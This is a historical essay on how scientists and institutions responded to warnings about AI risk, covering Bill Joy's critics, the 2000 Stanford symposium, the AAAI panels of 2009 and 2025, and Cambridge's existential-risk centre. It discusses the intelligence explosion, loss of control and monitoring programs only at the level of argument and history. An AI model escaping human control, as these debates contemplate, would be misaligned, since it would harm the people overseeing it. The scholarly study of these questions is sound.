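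Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, made partly because such weapons are hard to develop but easy for others to copy. The international convention banning them followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, and no inspectors had the power to find out. Joy recognised that checking would be difficult. Inspectors would have to enter commercial laboratories and look at trade secrets, and scientists would need a code of conduct and the courage to report colleagues. But he did not specify which research should stop, so a government could hardly adopt his proposal and a critic could hardly estimate what would be lost.

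Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, opposed relinquishment, Joy's proposed remedy, and argued that chips could get faster without becoming more intelligent, let alone able to reproduce. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, also opposed relinquishment, but he called Dertouzos's scepticism shortsighted and said he shared Joy's concern about technologies that copy themselves.

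### The missing brakes

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied on 13 April in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he could see the technology coming but not the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would get in its way.

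Brown and Duguid's main example of a technology that had once seemed unstoppable was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist at the California Institute of Technology predicted that uranium would heat homes and power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Accidents, protests, regulation and costs had held back construction. Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted it and protesters and regulators opposed it. Brown and Duguid said that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial.

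This is a good reply to Joy's claim that there were no brakes. But nuclear power stations are huge, expensive and easy to find, and Joy had argued that the new technologies were none of these. The kind of boycott that can ruin a seed company also can't stop somebody who wants to release a plague.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, addressed this more directly, arguing that nothing copies itself in isolation. An artificial replicator would at first be so fragile that it could survive only in the special environment its makers had built, and people could control that environment. They added that a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and that human hosts can organise against it. The argument about fragility is a strong objection to gray goo but a weaker one to an engineered disease, which would find a suitable environment in the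 human body. Brown and Duguid conceded that such technologies might do a great deal of damage, and maintained only that destroying society altogether was a problem of a different order. This left them disagreeing with Joy about whether the worst case was a catastrophe or extinction.

Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a threat does harm. The economist Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger but food production only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up, but his reasoning had also helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Yet Brown and Duguid thanked Joy for raising the alarm, because a warning can prompt people to prevent what it predicts. They called for "radically new institutions" to manage the new technologies. They described Joy's solution as scientists individually refusing dangerous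 work, but he had also called for treaties and inspections, so his position was closer to theirs than they acknowledged.

Brown and Duguid were more dismissive of robots. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old. That was a fair assessment of robots at the time, although AI systems have since far surpassed a five-year-old's command of language. They also cited a conference at MIT in 2000 where experts on humanlike robots collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero, on a scale from zero to five. This rating had no time limit, so it was at least as confident a forecast as Moravec's. Brown and Duguid accepted it without question, even though they had just shown how often technological forecasts fail.

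### Lanier on bad software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, criticized the forecasts themselves. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he described a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that computers will soon overwhelm them. He published it on the website Edge in November, and Wired printed it in December, according to Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

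Lanier's best argument concerned software, and he asked readers to judge it separately from his philosophy. For computers to design ever better successors, someone must first write a program that can start the process, and Lanier saw no sign that anyone could. Hardware was improving exponentially, but programs were getting slower and more bloated. His new laptop was faster in every respect than the one he had used ten years earlier, but it took all night to index its files for searching, while the old one had taken an hour.

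He gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work needed to solve it. One part of a computer may improve faster than another, and data then piles up between them. Disks, for example, had grown faster than the connections to them. Programmers must also keep new code compatible with old code. A small mistake can crash the whole program instead of making it slightly worse.

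Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that software would evolve by itself. Lanier replied that things that change quickly tend to change only a little. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He had worked on evolved software and thought that more than a decade of such research had produced impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. De Garis's difficulty in evolving useful modules fits this assessment.

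Joy agreed that software was bad. He had spent twenty years trying to make it reliable and wrote that it was "not nearly there yet". But he concluded that people who could not build a dependable program should be frightened of building machines far more powerful than themselves. Lanier thought bad software would prevent such machines from arriving and make biological weapons expensive to design. Both can be right about different machines, because poor software gives some protection against a robot that needs brilliant software but none against a virus that can spread without software.

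Lanier's prediction depended on software developing over the next fifty years as it had over the previous fifty. It did not, because researchers learned to train large neural networks on data instead of writing out every rule. He was right, more broadly, that faster chips do not produce better programs without new ideas.

In the same essay, Lanier also often dismissed the forecasts by association. He called them an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of the world, and compared the whole outlook to Marxism. He wondered whether Turing, during the hormone treatment the courts forced on him, had argued for thinking machines as an escape from his sexuality and mortality. The dates rule this out, because Turing published his paper on the imitation game in 1950 and the treatment began in 1952. Even if the dates had fitted, Turing's unhappiness would not have made his argument wrong.

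### The Stanford symposium

Joy had already faced some of the forecasters in person at a public symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The other panellists were the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the Wired editor Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza.

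Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. In it, the organisers called the scenarios of Kurzweil and Moravec surrealistic and often shocking but insisted that their books were "not the works of crackpots", evidently because they expected some people to think otherwise.

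The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an audience member's account, estimates that 700 to 800 people came. Hofstadter told them he had deliberately stacked the panel, leaving out people who thought intelligence needed a biological brain, because he did not want another argument about whether a machine could be conscious. This kept the discussion on what might happen, but the forecasters faced no thorough sceptic that afternoon. Joy was the only speaker who opposed them strongly, and he shared their expectations about the technology.

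Moravec replied to Joy in a talk transcribed as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. He argued that societies develop defences against new dangers as bodies develop immune systems. He said that anyone can learn to make dynamite, yet bombings remain isolated, and that if somebody created a disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it. Using one of Joy's own premises, he also argued that if these technologies needed no special materials and could be developed on a small scale, and if every small improvement gave a company an advantage over its rivals, the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero".

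That was a serious objection to relinquishment, and Joy's essay did not fully answer it. The comparison with dynamite is weaker. Dynamite spreads only when people choose to make more of it, so defenders have time between explosions. A disease keeps spreading while they work, and Moravec accepted that there might be considerable damage first.

Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil presented a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on software and hardware. The audience laughed, including the person who wrote the account. Joy had written that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that his work made the world more dangerous. The joke exaggerated this and made him look ridiculous without addressing his argument. Within half an hour, however, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

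Hofstadter told an interviewer that the books of Kurzweil and Moravec blended good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that separating them was very hard, and compared the result to fine food mixed with dog excrement. He found their world unsavoury in many ways but had entered it because he thought somebody should sort out the confusion. At a later Singularity Summit, he was sceptical about the short timescales but complained that mainstream scientists were not taking the central ideas seriously, according to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*. He had not found serious arguments that would rule those ideas out. His distaste suggests one reason other scientists stayed silent. Anyone who wanted to discuss machine intelligence first had to deal with claims about immortality, and many scientists presumably preferred to work on other things.

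### The rapture of the geeks

In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main international society of electrical engineers, devoted a special issue to the singularity. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008) lists Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the science writer John Horgan among the contributors. *The singularity*, another notice of the issue, adds the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. The magazine also asked prominent scientists and technologists whether they expected the singularity or conscious machines. *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), one reader's account, reports a great deal of scepticism among the contributors, who aimed their scorn mainly at immortality, uploading minds to computers and runaway AI.

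Glenn Zorpette's introduction in IEEE Spectrum, *Waiting for the Rapture*, set the tone. He began with the ancient wish to escape death, wrote of the "creed" of those who believe in the singularity, and explained why people called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". In some Christians' belief, the rapture is the moment when God will lift the faithful up to heaven. Eric Horvitz, a leading AI researcher at Microsoft, made a similar comparison the following year.

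The comparison with a longed-for salvation fits people who hoped to upload their minds and live for ever, and it gives a reason to check whether their hopes influenced the dates they predicted. Armstrong and Sotala later checked and found little sign of such influence. In any case, hoping for something doesn't make it impossible. The comparison fits Vinge poorly, however, since he viewed the singularity with more dread than longing.

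Zorpette took part of the subject seriously. An abridged version of his article in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) describes the subject as much more than a kind of science fiction and expects computers to become stupendously powerful. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) reports the magazine's own complaint that the debate was "too rarely a real argument" and that people were too fixated on avoiding death. Yet the magazine had opened its issue with that fixation, and an engineer who read only the first page could easily have concluded that concern about powerful machines was in the same category as the hope of immortality.

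Other contributors argued about the forecasts. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) objected to extrapolating exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Hofstadter had made a related point elsewhere, that seemingly exponential growth may be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. This is a fair warning about any date Kurzweil drew from a graph, though it cannot show whether the curve will flatten before or after machines overtake people.

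Horgan argued that nobody would recreate consciousness in a computer any time soon, because neuroscientists understood the brain too poorly. The issue's report on brain research supported his view of the science. Gerry Rubin, who directed a laboratory that was mapping the fruit fly's brain, expected the mapping to take twenty years and to bring researchers only a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. That was strong evidence against Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain by the 2020s. It was less relevant to the danger, because a machine can be powerful without being conscious or working like a brain. A physicist gave a broader reason for doubt in a blog post on the issue, *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), writing that evolution has packed an enormous amount of information into the brain's structure, which AI researchers would somehow have to reproduce.

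Vinge used the issue to defend a very fast intelligence explosion. In an extract in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's latest ideas about the singularity*, a research group finally gets an experiment right and the result transforms the world within hours. He pointed to the Slammer worm, a hostile program that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and to early humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. The worm is a poor analogy because it only copied itself and never became more intelligent. Humans are a better comparison, but the changes they made took many thousands of years, so their example supports a large change more than a sudden one.

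### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter had never found the future Kurzweil predicted attractive. In an interview reported by Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* in 2008, he said a world with AI would be "too alien for me" and that Kurzweil's ideas, if they came true, would "spell the end of human life". He could say this calmly because he thought that future was far off. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on why today's AI terrifies him*, computers seemed rigid to him when he started out, and he expected AI to take hundreds of years.

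In a podcast interview released in June 2023, Hofstadter said that progress had surprised him, and he compared his terror to watching a tsunami approach. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him as saying it was not clear whether AI would end humanity, but that this was "certainly conceivable". If it did not, he feared it would make humanity a small and almost insignificant phenomenon. The speed of progress had therefore changed when he expected this to happen much more than it had changed his view of the outcome.

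Hofstadter also had a theoretical reason. His books explained the self as a kind of loop, in which a mind represents itself and is changed by what it represents. The new language models were feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of one. A commenter who quoted this remark in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* pointed to research showing that some feed-forward networks can also work as recurrent ones, which do contain loops. A chatbot also takes in each word it has produced before it chooses the next. Hofstadter may therefore have given up more of his theory than he needed to, but he had still been wrong about what such machines could do. He said the human mind now seemed less mysterious and less impenetrably complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher,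 Bach*.

Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than the interview made it look. He had voiced such fears in private since at least 2014, and once told a room of about twenty Google engineers that he was "terrified". In public he kept criticising language models, and many people cited him as an authority on their limits. He still did not trust the models after he changed his mind. In a criticism of GPT-4 quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he wrote that it was a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities about it.

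## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future, including whether people might lose control of it. The AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned the study. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) recalled that AI was then beginning to reach real-world applications, and that he thought researchers had a responsibility to understand and address its effects on society.

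Public anxiety about AI was another motive for the study. AAAI's description of the study cited Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the singularity, films about machines that escape control, and Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in laws. AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human intelligence, respond to the fear of losing control of them, and report on the "myths and potential realities" behind such anxieties.

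### The members and their meeting

The panel had 25 members and was co-chaired by Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The other members included the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that built the driverless car Stanley. Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Warwick, de Garis and Joy were not members. Hofstadter had invited the forecasters to speak at Stanford, but AAAI chose established AI researchers, so anyone on the panel who took the danger seriously would be from within the profession.

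The members divided into three groups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of progress and concerns about control. Milind Tambe chaired the group on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz chaired the group on ethics and law.

After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their experiments, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The panel's co-chairs wanted to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been, but in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), they wrote that the symbolism stopped there.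 They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its researchers found somewhat disappointing. The co-chairs said they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. In 2024, however, Horvitz recalled choosing it for the connection with the biologists.

### What the panel concluded

McAllester's group started with lay people's fears about AI. Its members thought the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the more ordinary problems and opportunities of using AI. The group also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They did not say how many members dissented.

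The group proposed telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to teach them how AI could improve their lives, and to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

Yet the members agreed that researchers should work on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a program means establishing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within certain limits whatever happens. This is difficult when a system must act in surroundings its designers did not foresee. Wiener had raised a similar difficulty in 1960 with his checkers example. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman suggested either provable constraints on a system's behaviour or a separate program that monitors it as it runs.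 The panel thus supported research that would help guard against a loss of control, though it doubted that one would happen.

The other groups covered nearer-term problems. They recommended research on protecting privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on handing control smoothly between a machine and a person. They discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes unexpected damage, and how machines that seem to have feelings affect the people who deal with them. They also imagined malicious software that learns about a person over a long period and then acts in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they wanted researchers to prepare defences before any evidence appeared. The panel was more willing to prepare for dangers nobody had yet seen when it could picture how they would arise from existing technology.

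### The missing rationale

Horvitz and Selman wrote that scientists should share the rationale for their comfort, but did not give it themselves. The closest they came was the remark about disappointing progress. Slow progress is a reason to expect human-level machines later, but it does not rebut Good's argument about what would happen once they arrived.

Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish several kinds, so that they could use technical work to assess how likely and how risky each was. That was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a campaign to tell the public that the likelihood was low. If the members found every version they had read implausible, a paragraph on each would have let readers judge their reasons.

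The interim report also gives no dates for when machines might equal people, although AAAI had asked about the timing of AI's successes. *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), IJCAI's programme entry for a public briefing at an international AI conference on 15 July, still described Tambe's group as working on the nature and timing of disruptive advances. In the August report, the corresponding group deals with "shorter-term challenges". Vinge and Kurzweil had at least given dates that could turn out to be wrong, whereas a statement that something is unlikely can't be checked if it has neither a probability nor a deadline.

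The final report might have supplied what was missing, but *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), reprinted in a book about the singularity, still described it as not yet issued. AAAI's page about the study still offers only the interim report and the briefing slides.

Two of the panel's members, Dietterich and Horvitz, later published *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015) in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion ran counter to what was known about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems in learning and reasoning, the work grows so fast that no computer could solve large cases exactly. Each further improvement a machine made to itself might therefore take far more work.

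This objection is stronger than disappointment with the field, and it recalls the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described in 1973. But the limits apply to people too. Human brains rely on approximate answers, and a machine could find better approximations without violating any theorem. The argument is a reason to doubt that machines could improve without limit, but it does not show that they would stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth, and that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability.

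They also pointed out that a machine might not need much intelligence to be dangerous if people gave it control of weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules. Warwick had eventually reached a similar view about fighting machines. They thought computer scientists should keep investigating how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and remote, but gave higher priority to software errors, cyberattacks and other near-term problems.

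Horvitz remained optimistic that people would not lose control of AI. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", he said in ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*, because he expected people to be proactive about how they used AI. His reasoning makes safety depend partly on people continuing to work on it, which is hard to reconcile with telling them not to worry.

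### Which forecasters the panel had in mind

Kurzweil was the only living forecaster Horvitz and Selman named. They presented him as the best representative of the utopian outlook and cited his book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same title as signs of growing urgency among non-experts. AAAI's description of the study had also named Good and Vinge. Neither document mentions Warwick, de Garis, Moravec or Joy.

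Horvitz and Selman traced the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films about robots out of control. Readers who knew only the interim report would not have learned that academics such as Wiener and Vinge had seriously argued that such dangers existed. By grouping futurists with science-fiction authors, the co-chairs made the worry look as if it came from outside AI. One would expect this from Gieryn's account of boundary-work, although AAAI's description mentioned Good and Vinge, so the society knew of academic sources.

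In later slides, Selman wrote more directly that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had felt they were "too alarmist" and perhaps overhyped. This is the clearest evidence from an insider that the tone and origin of the warnings counted against them. But it is a brief recollection from about five years later, and Selman did not say whose warnings he meant. Kurzweil, whose book the co-chairs had singled out, was mostly an optimist, and Moravec was not an outsider to AI.

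### Scientists who worry

The public heard about the panel before the interim report came out. On 26 July 2009 the New York Times ran a front-page article about it by John Markoff, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The headline gave almost the opposite impression from the one the panel intended. In a blog post called *The Singularity*, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) wrote that the article read a bit like a bad science-fiction story. Yet it concerned a meeting of what he called reasonable AI people, several of whom he knew well. He thought the press coverage made the subject look silly, rather than anything the panel had done.

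Horvitz himself was dismissive of some believers in the singularity. In 2009 he compared its appeal to that of the rapture, as IEEE Spectrum had done the year before. In a later interview he said that expecting an automated receptionist to turn into something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. However, few people who feared AI expected a receptionist to improve unaided. Engineers did get from kites to jumbo jets, and Good had asked what would happen when machines could do engineering too. Horvitz also said in that interview that he had mixed feelings about the singularity.

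McAllester disagreed with the panel's general view much more sharply, although he had chaired the group that reviewed the danger. He told Fortnow that the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, starting with automated help systems that were actually helpful. Then a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same, in what he called the "AI chain reaction". Someone later asked him whether the group had made progress in sharing its rationale. He replied that many members had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss a chain reaction within a few decades and was trying as hard as he could to make one happen.

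McAllester's first milestone has arrived, since people now converse easily with chatbots, but that doesn't settle whether the second will follow. The panel's expert on the danger held a view close to Vinge's, and readers of the interim report could not have known this.

Fortnow, by contrast, believed that people have self-awareness and powers of reasoning that no machine can match, so the singularity would never happen. His readers, many apparently mathematicians or computer scientists, asked him to state this more formally, and one compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could synthesise organic compounds. Computer scientists had different reasons for dismissing the singularity, and some did not dismiss it at all.

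### A hearing or a dismissal?

The panel was apparently the first time AAAI had formally considered the possibility of losing control of AI. Its 25 prominent researchers asked for research on verification and on the intelligence explosion, which academics could cite to justify working on the subject. The researchers were also sceptical and recommended better communication to address public fear, so colleagues could cite the same document to dismiss the subject.

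The proposal to reassure the public probably confirmed the existing stigma more than it created any. Talk of robot rule had embarrassed researchers for decades, and there is no sign that anyone lost a grant or a job because of the interim report. Its main fault was that it gave doubters an authority to cite but no argument. The AI researcher Itamar Arel, replying to the 2012 reprint, thought the panel reflected the field's disappointment at not having had a breakthrough. He warned that simply dismissing the possibility of human-level machines might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was much friendlier. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and wrote that nobody need "cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

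The panel's willingness to consider these concerns had more lasting effects than its scepticism. The discussions led Horvitz to propose a permanent programme at Stanford University, which accepted it in 2014. Under this programme, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, experts assess the field every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the programme's topics and asked what research might make a dangerous superintelligence less likely. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", but worried that they might slow or stop valuable AI research. He evidently saw no conflict between investigating the danger and protecting the field from fear of it.

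Other researchers also discussed the subject at their conferences. In 2013 Stuart Russell, who co-wrote AI's standard textbook, chaired a session called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", a title very similar to that of de Garis's 1989 article. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial". The speakers included Thrun, who had been on the AAAI panel, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks. The AAAI panel had included nobody from such an institute.

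Selman thought that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds roughly five years after Asilomar, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had long written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, and now they could connect the two. On this account, working technology persuaded researchers after two decades of forecasts had failed to. Selman also considered the success of neural networks evidence for the view of Moravec, one of the forecasters, that slow hardware had held AI back. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

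### The 2025 panel

AAAI held another presidential panel on the future of the field, which published its report in March 2025. Francesca Rossi, the outgoing president, chaired a group of 24 researchers who covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly online calls, and met in person for a day in January. One topic was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

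The 2025 panel also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20 percent of respondents were students, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Respondents chose to take part, so they were not a random sample, and relatively few worked for companies, where much of the most advanced AI is built. Even so, readers could see from the survey how opinion was divided, which they could not see from the phrase "overall skepticism" in 2009.

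According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 percent of survey respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could think this and still expect AGI soon by another method. Companies have since combined larger systems with new training methods, so even the arrival of AGI would not show whether the majority was right. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds", confusing the survey's respondents with the 24 panellists.

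Of the respondents, 77 percent prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Few people would openly prefer an unacceptable balance, so the answers are little evidence of how many feared losing control. They also cannot be compared with the 2009 panel's view, because nobody in 2009 counted votes on such a choice.

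By 2025, the place of human-level AI in the discussion had changed more measurably than opinion about it. In 2009 the co-chairs introduced machines with human-level or greater intelligence mainly through lay people's fears and film plots. In 2025 general intelligence was a research topic in its own right. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) records that members of the 2025 panel chose it as the first topic in a series of video discussions of their report.

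## How later advocates handled the reputation they inherited

In the spring of 2012, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees were planning a research centre at the University of Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. They wanted it to study risks that could wipe out humanity, including risks from AI. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalled telling Rees that people regarded some of these subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said this was why the project mattered, because serious risks might not be getting the attention they deserved.

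Warwick had announced that robots would rule. Over the next few years, Price, Rees and other careful advocates mostly made conditional claims and proposed research, and they thought hard about how other scientists saw the subject.

### Borrowing Cambridge's reputation

The founders decided that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) should act as a "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to move neglected risks away from the fringes, and then work out which ones mattered. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, was well placed to help.

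When the university announced the proposal in November 2012, Price was cautious about dates. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, quoted his prediction that intelligence would escape "the constraints of biology" in this century or the next. That range covered almost 190 years, compared with 25 for Vinge's. The caution suited the evidence, but it also meant that hardly anyone then alive would live to see the forecast proved wrong.

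The University of Cambridge presented AI as one of several possible "extinction-level" risks for its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to examine, alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. A scientist could therefore support the centre without having any opinion about superintelligence.

In The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?*, Price admitted that people tended to see the danger from AI as "a flaky concern". He replied that dismissing it was dangerous because nobody knew how serious the risk was or when it might arrive. The reporter brought up HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the film *I, Robot*. Price himself compared the danger to the way humans have threatened other species by spreading across the planet and using up the resources they depend on. Warwick had also argued from the human treatment of animals, but he imagined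 machines that farmed and hunted people. Price's version doesn't require machines to want to dominate, since people have usually destroyed habitats without meaning to harm the animals.

Price said he wanted to push such risks "forward in the respectable scientific community", and Gizmodo wondered whether anyone would take him and his colleagues seriously. He did not say in these remarks how the concern had come to seem flaky. He came closest to saying what was to blame in April 2016, when he urged politicians, in evidence to a parliamentary committee (*Written evidence submitted by Professor Huw Price (ROB0031)*), not to put the issue off because it seemed "too much like science fiction".

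The association with science fiction was much older than Warwick's book. Price quoted Good, who had written in the 1960s that his remarks might appear fanciful but were "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction". Good took a figure of £100 billion for the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the economy, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be hugely harmful instead of hugely beneficial. Price used this to present AI as an important unknown. He asked the government for a standing body to monitor it over the long term, a far more modest request than Joy's proposal to give up some research.

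### Reputation traps

Price later called this problem a "reputation trap". A subject is in one when its reputation is so bad that mainstream researchers who approach it with an open mind risk their own. Most therefore stay away, and nobody listens to the people already in the trap, however good their evidence, because they are already disreputable.

Price's main example was cold fusion. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a news conference that they had found evidence of nuclear fusion at around room temperature. Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed. Messinger, Metzler and Price recount in *Gatekeeping* (2026) that within months other scientists regarded the claims as disreputable as well as false. Price thought the reasoning had since become circular: scientists ignored new positive results because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience,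 and they considered it pseudoscience because the old experiments had failed.

Price accepted that reputation traps usually help science, because they spare researchers from re-examining every rejected idea. He objected to them when wrongly dismissing an idea would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it. This is true of possible catastrophes, since ignoring a real one could be fatal and a needless study only wastes some money. But the argument applies to every claim of catastrophe, including absurd ones, so someone still has to decide which are worth studying.

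Price's own experience shows how hard that is, since neither scientists' reputations nor his own judgement of the physics proved a good guide. In 2011 he and a physicist friend compared two unlikely reports from Italy. One was that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and the other was that an engineer, Andrea Rossi, had built a cold-fusion reactor that produced useful heat. The friend thought the neutrino report more plausible because respectable scientists had done the work. Price favoured Rossi because of the physics, and they bet a dinner on it. The neutrino result came from a badly connected optical cable. In 2015 Price still had high hopes of winning the bet and wrote that cold fusion would soon be mainstream. But Rossi's backer refused to pay him an $89 million success fee, Rossi sued, and they settled out of court in 2017. Price went to a demonstration of the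 reactor in Stockholm that November and was not impressed.

Price and his colleagues organised a workshop on the subject in 2017, and they attributed AI's reputation to a general cause rather than to Warwick or de Garis. This differs from the case of cold fusion, which got its reputation after a sensational announcement. They argued that catastrophic risks from new technology are novel and rare, so data are scarce and researchers have to speculate, which pushes them to the fringes of science. This would be true of AI even without sensational warnings. The problem was not unique to AI, since the workshop's speakers included people who had met it in their own work on nanotechnology and geoengineering as well as AI.

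### The Singularity Institute changes its name

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that wanted to make superintelligence safe, had to deal with the reputation of one forecaster, Ray Kurzweil. In 2012 one of its members posted *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity Institute* on the website LessWrong and described an example. A potential supporter had sent the short summary on the institute's website to an AI researcher, asking whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technology.

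The summary did not mention accelerating technology. The institute was worried about Good's intelligence explosion, which could happen whether or not computers kept getting cheaper at a regular rate. But according to the post, after the success of *The Singularity Is Near*, most people took "singularity" to mean Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technology. A friend in Britain never used the word when he talked about AI risk, because people he knew thought that kind of singularity was "a bit mental".

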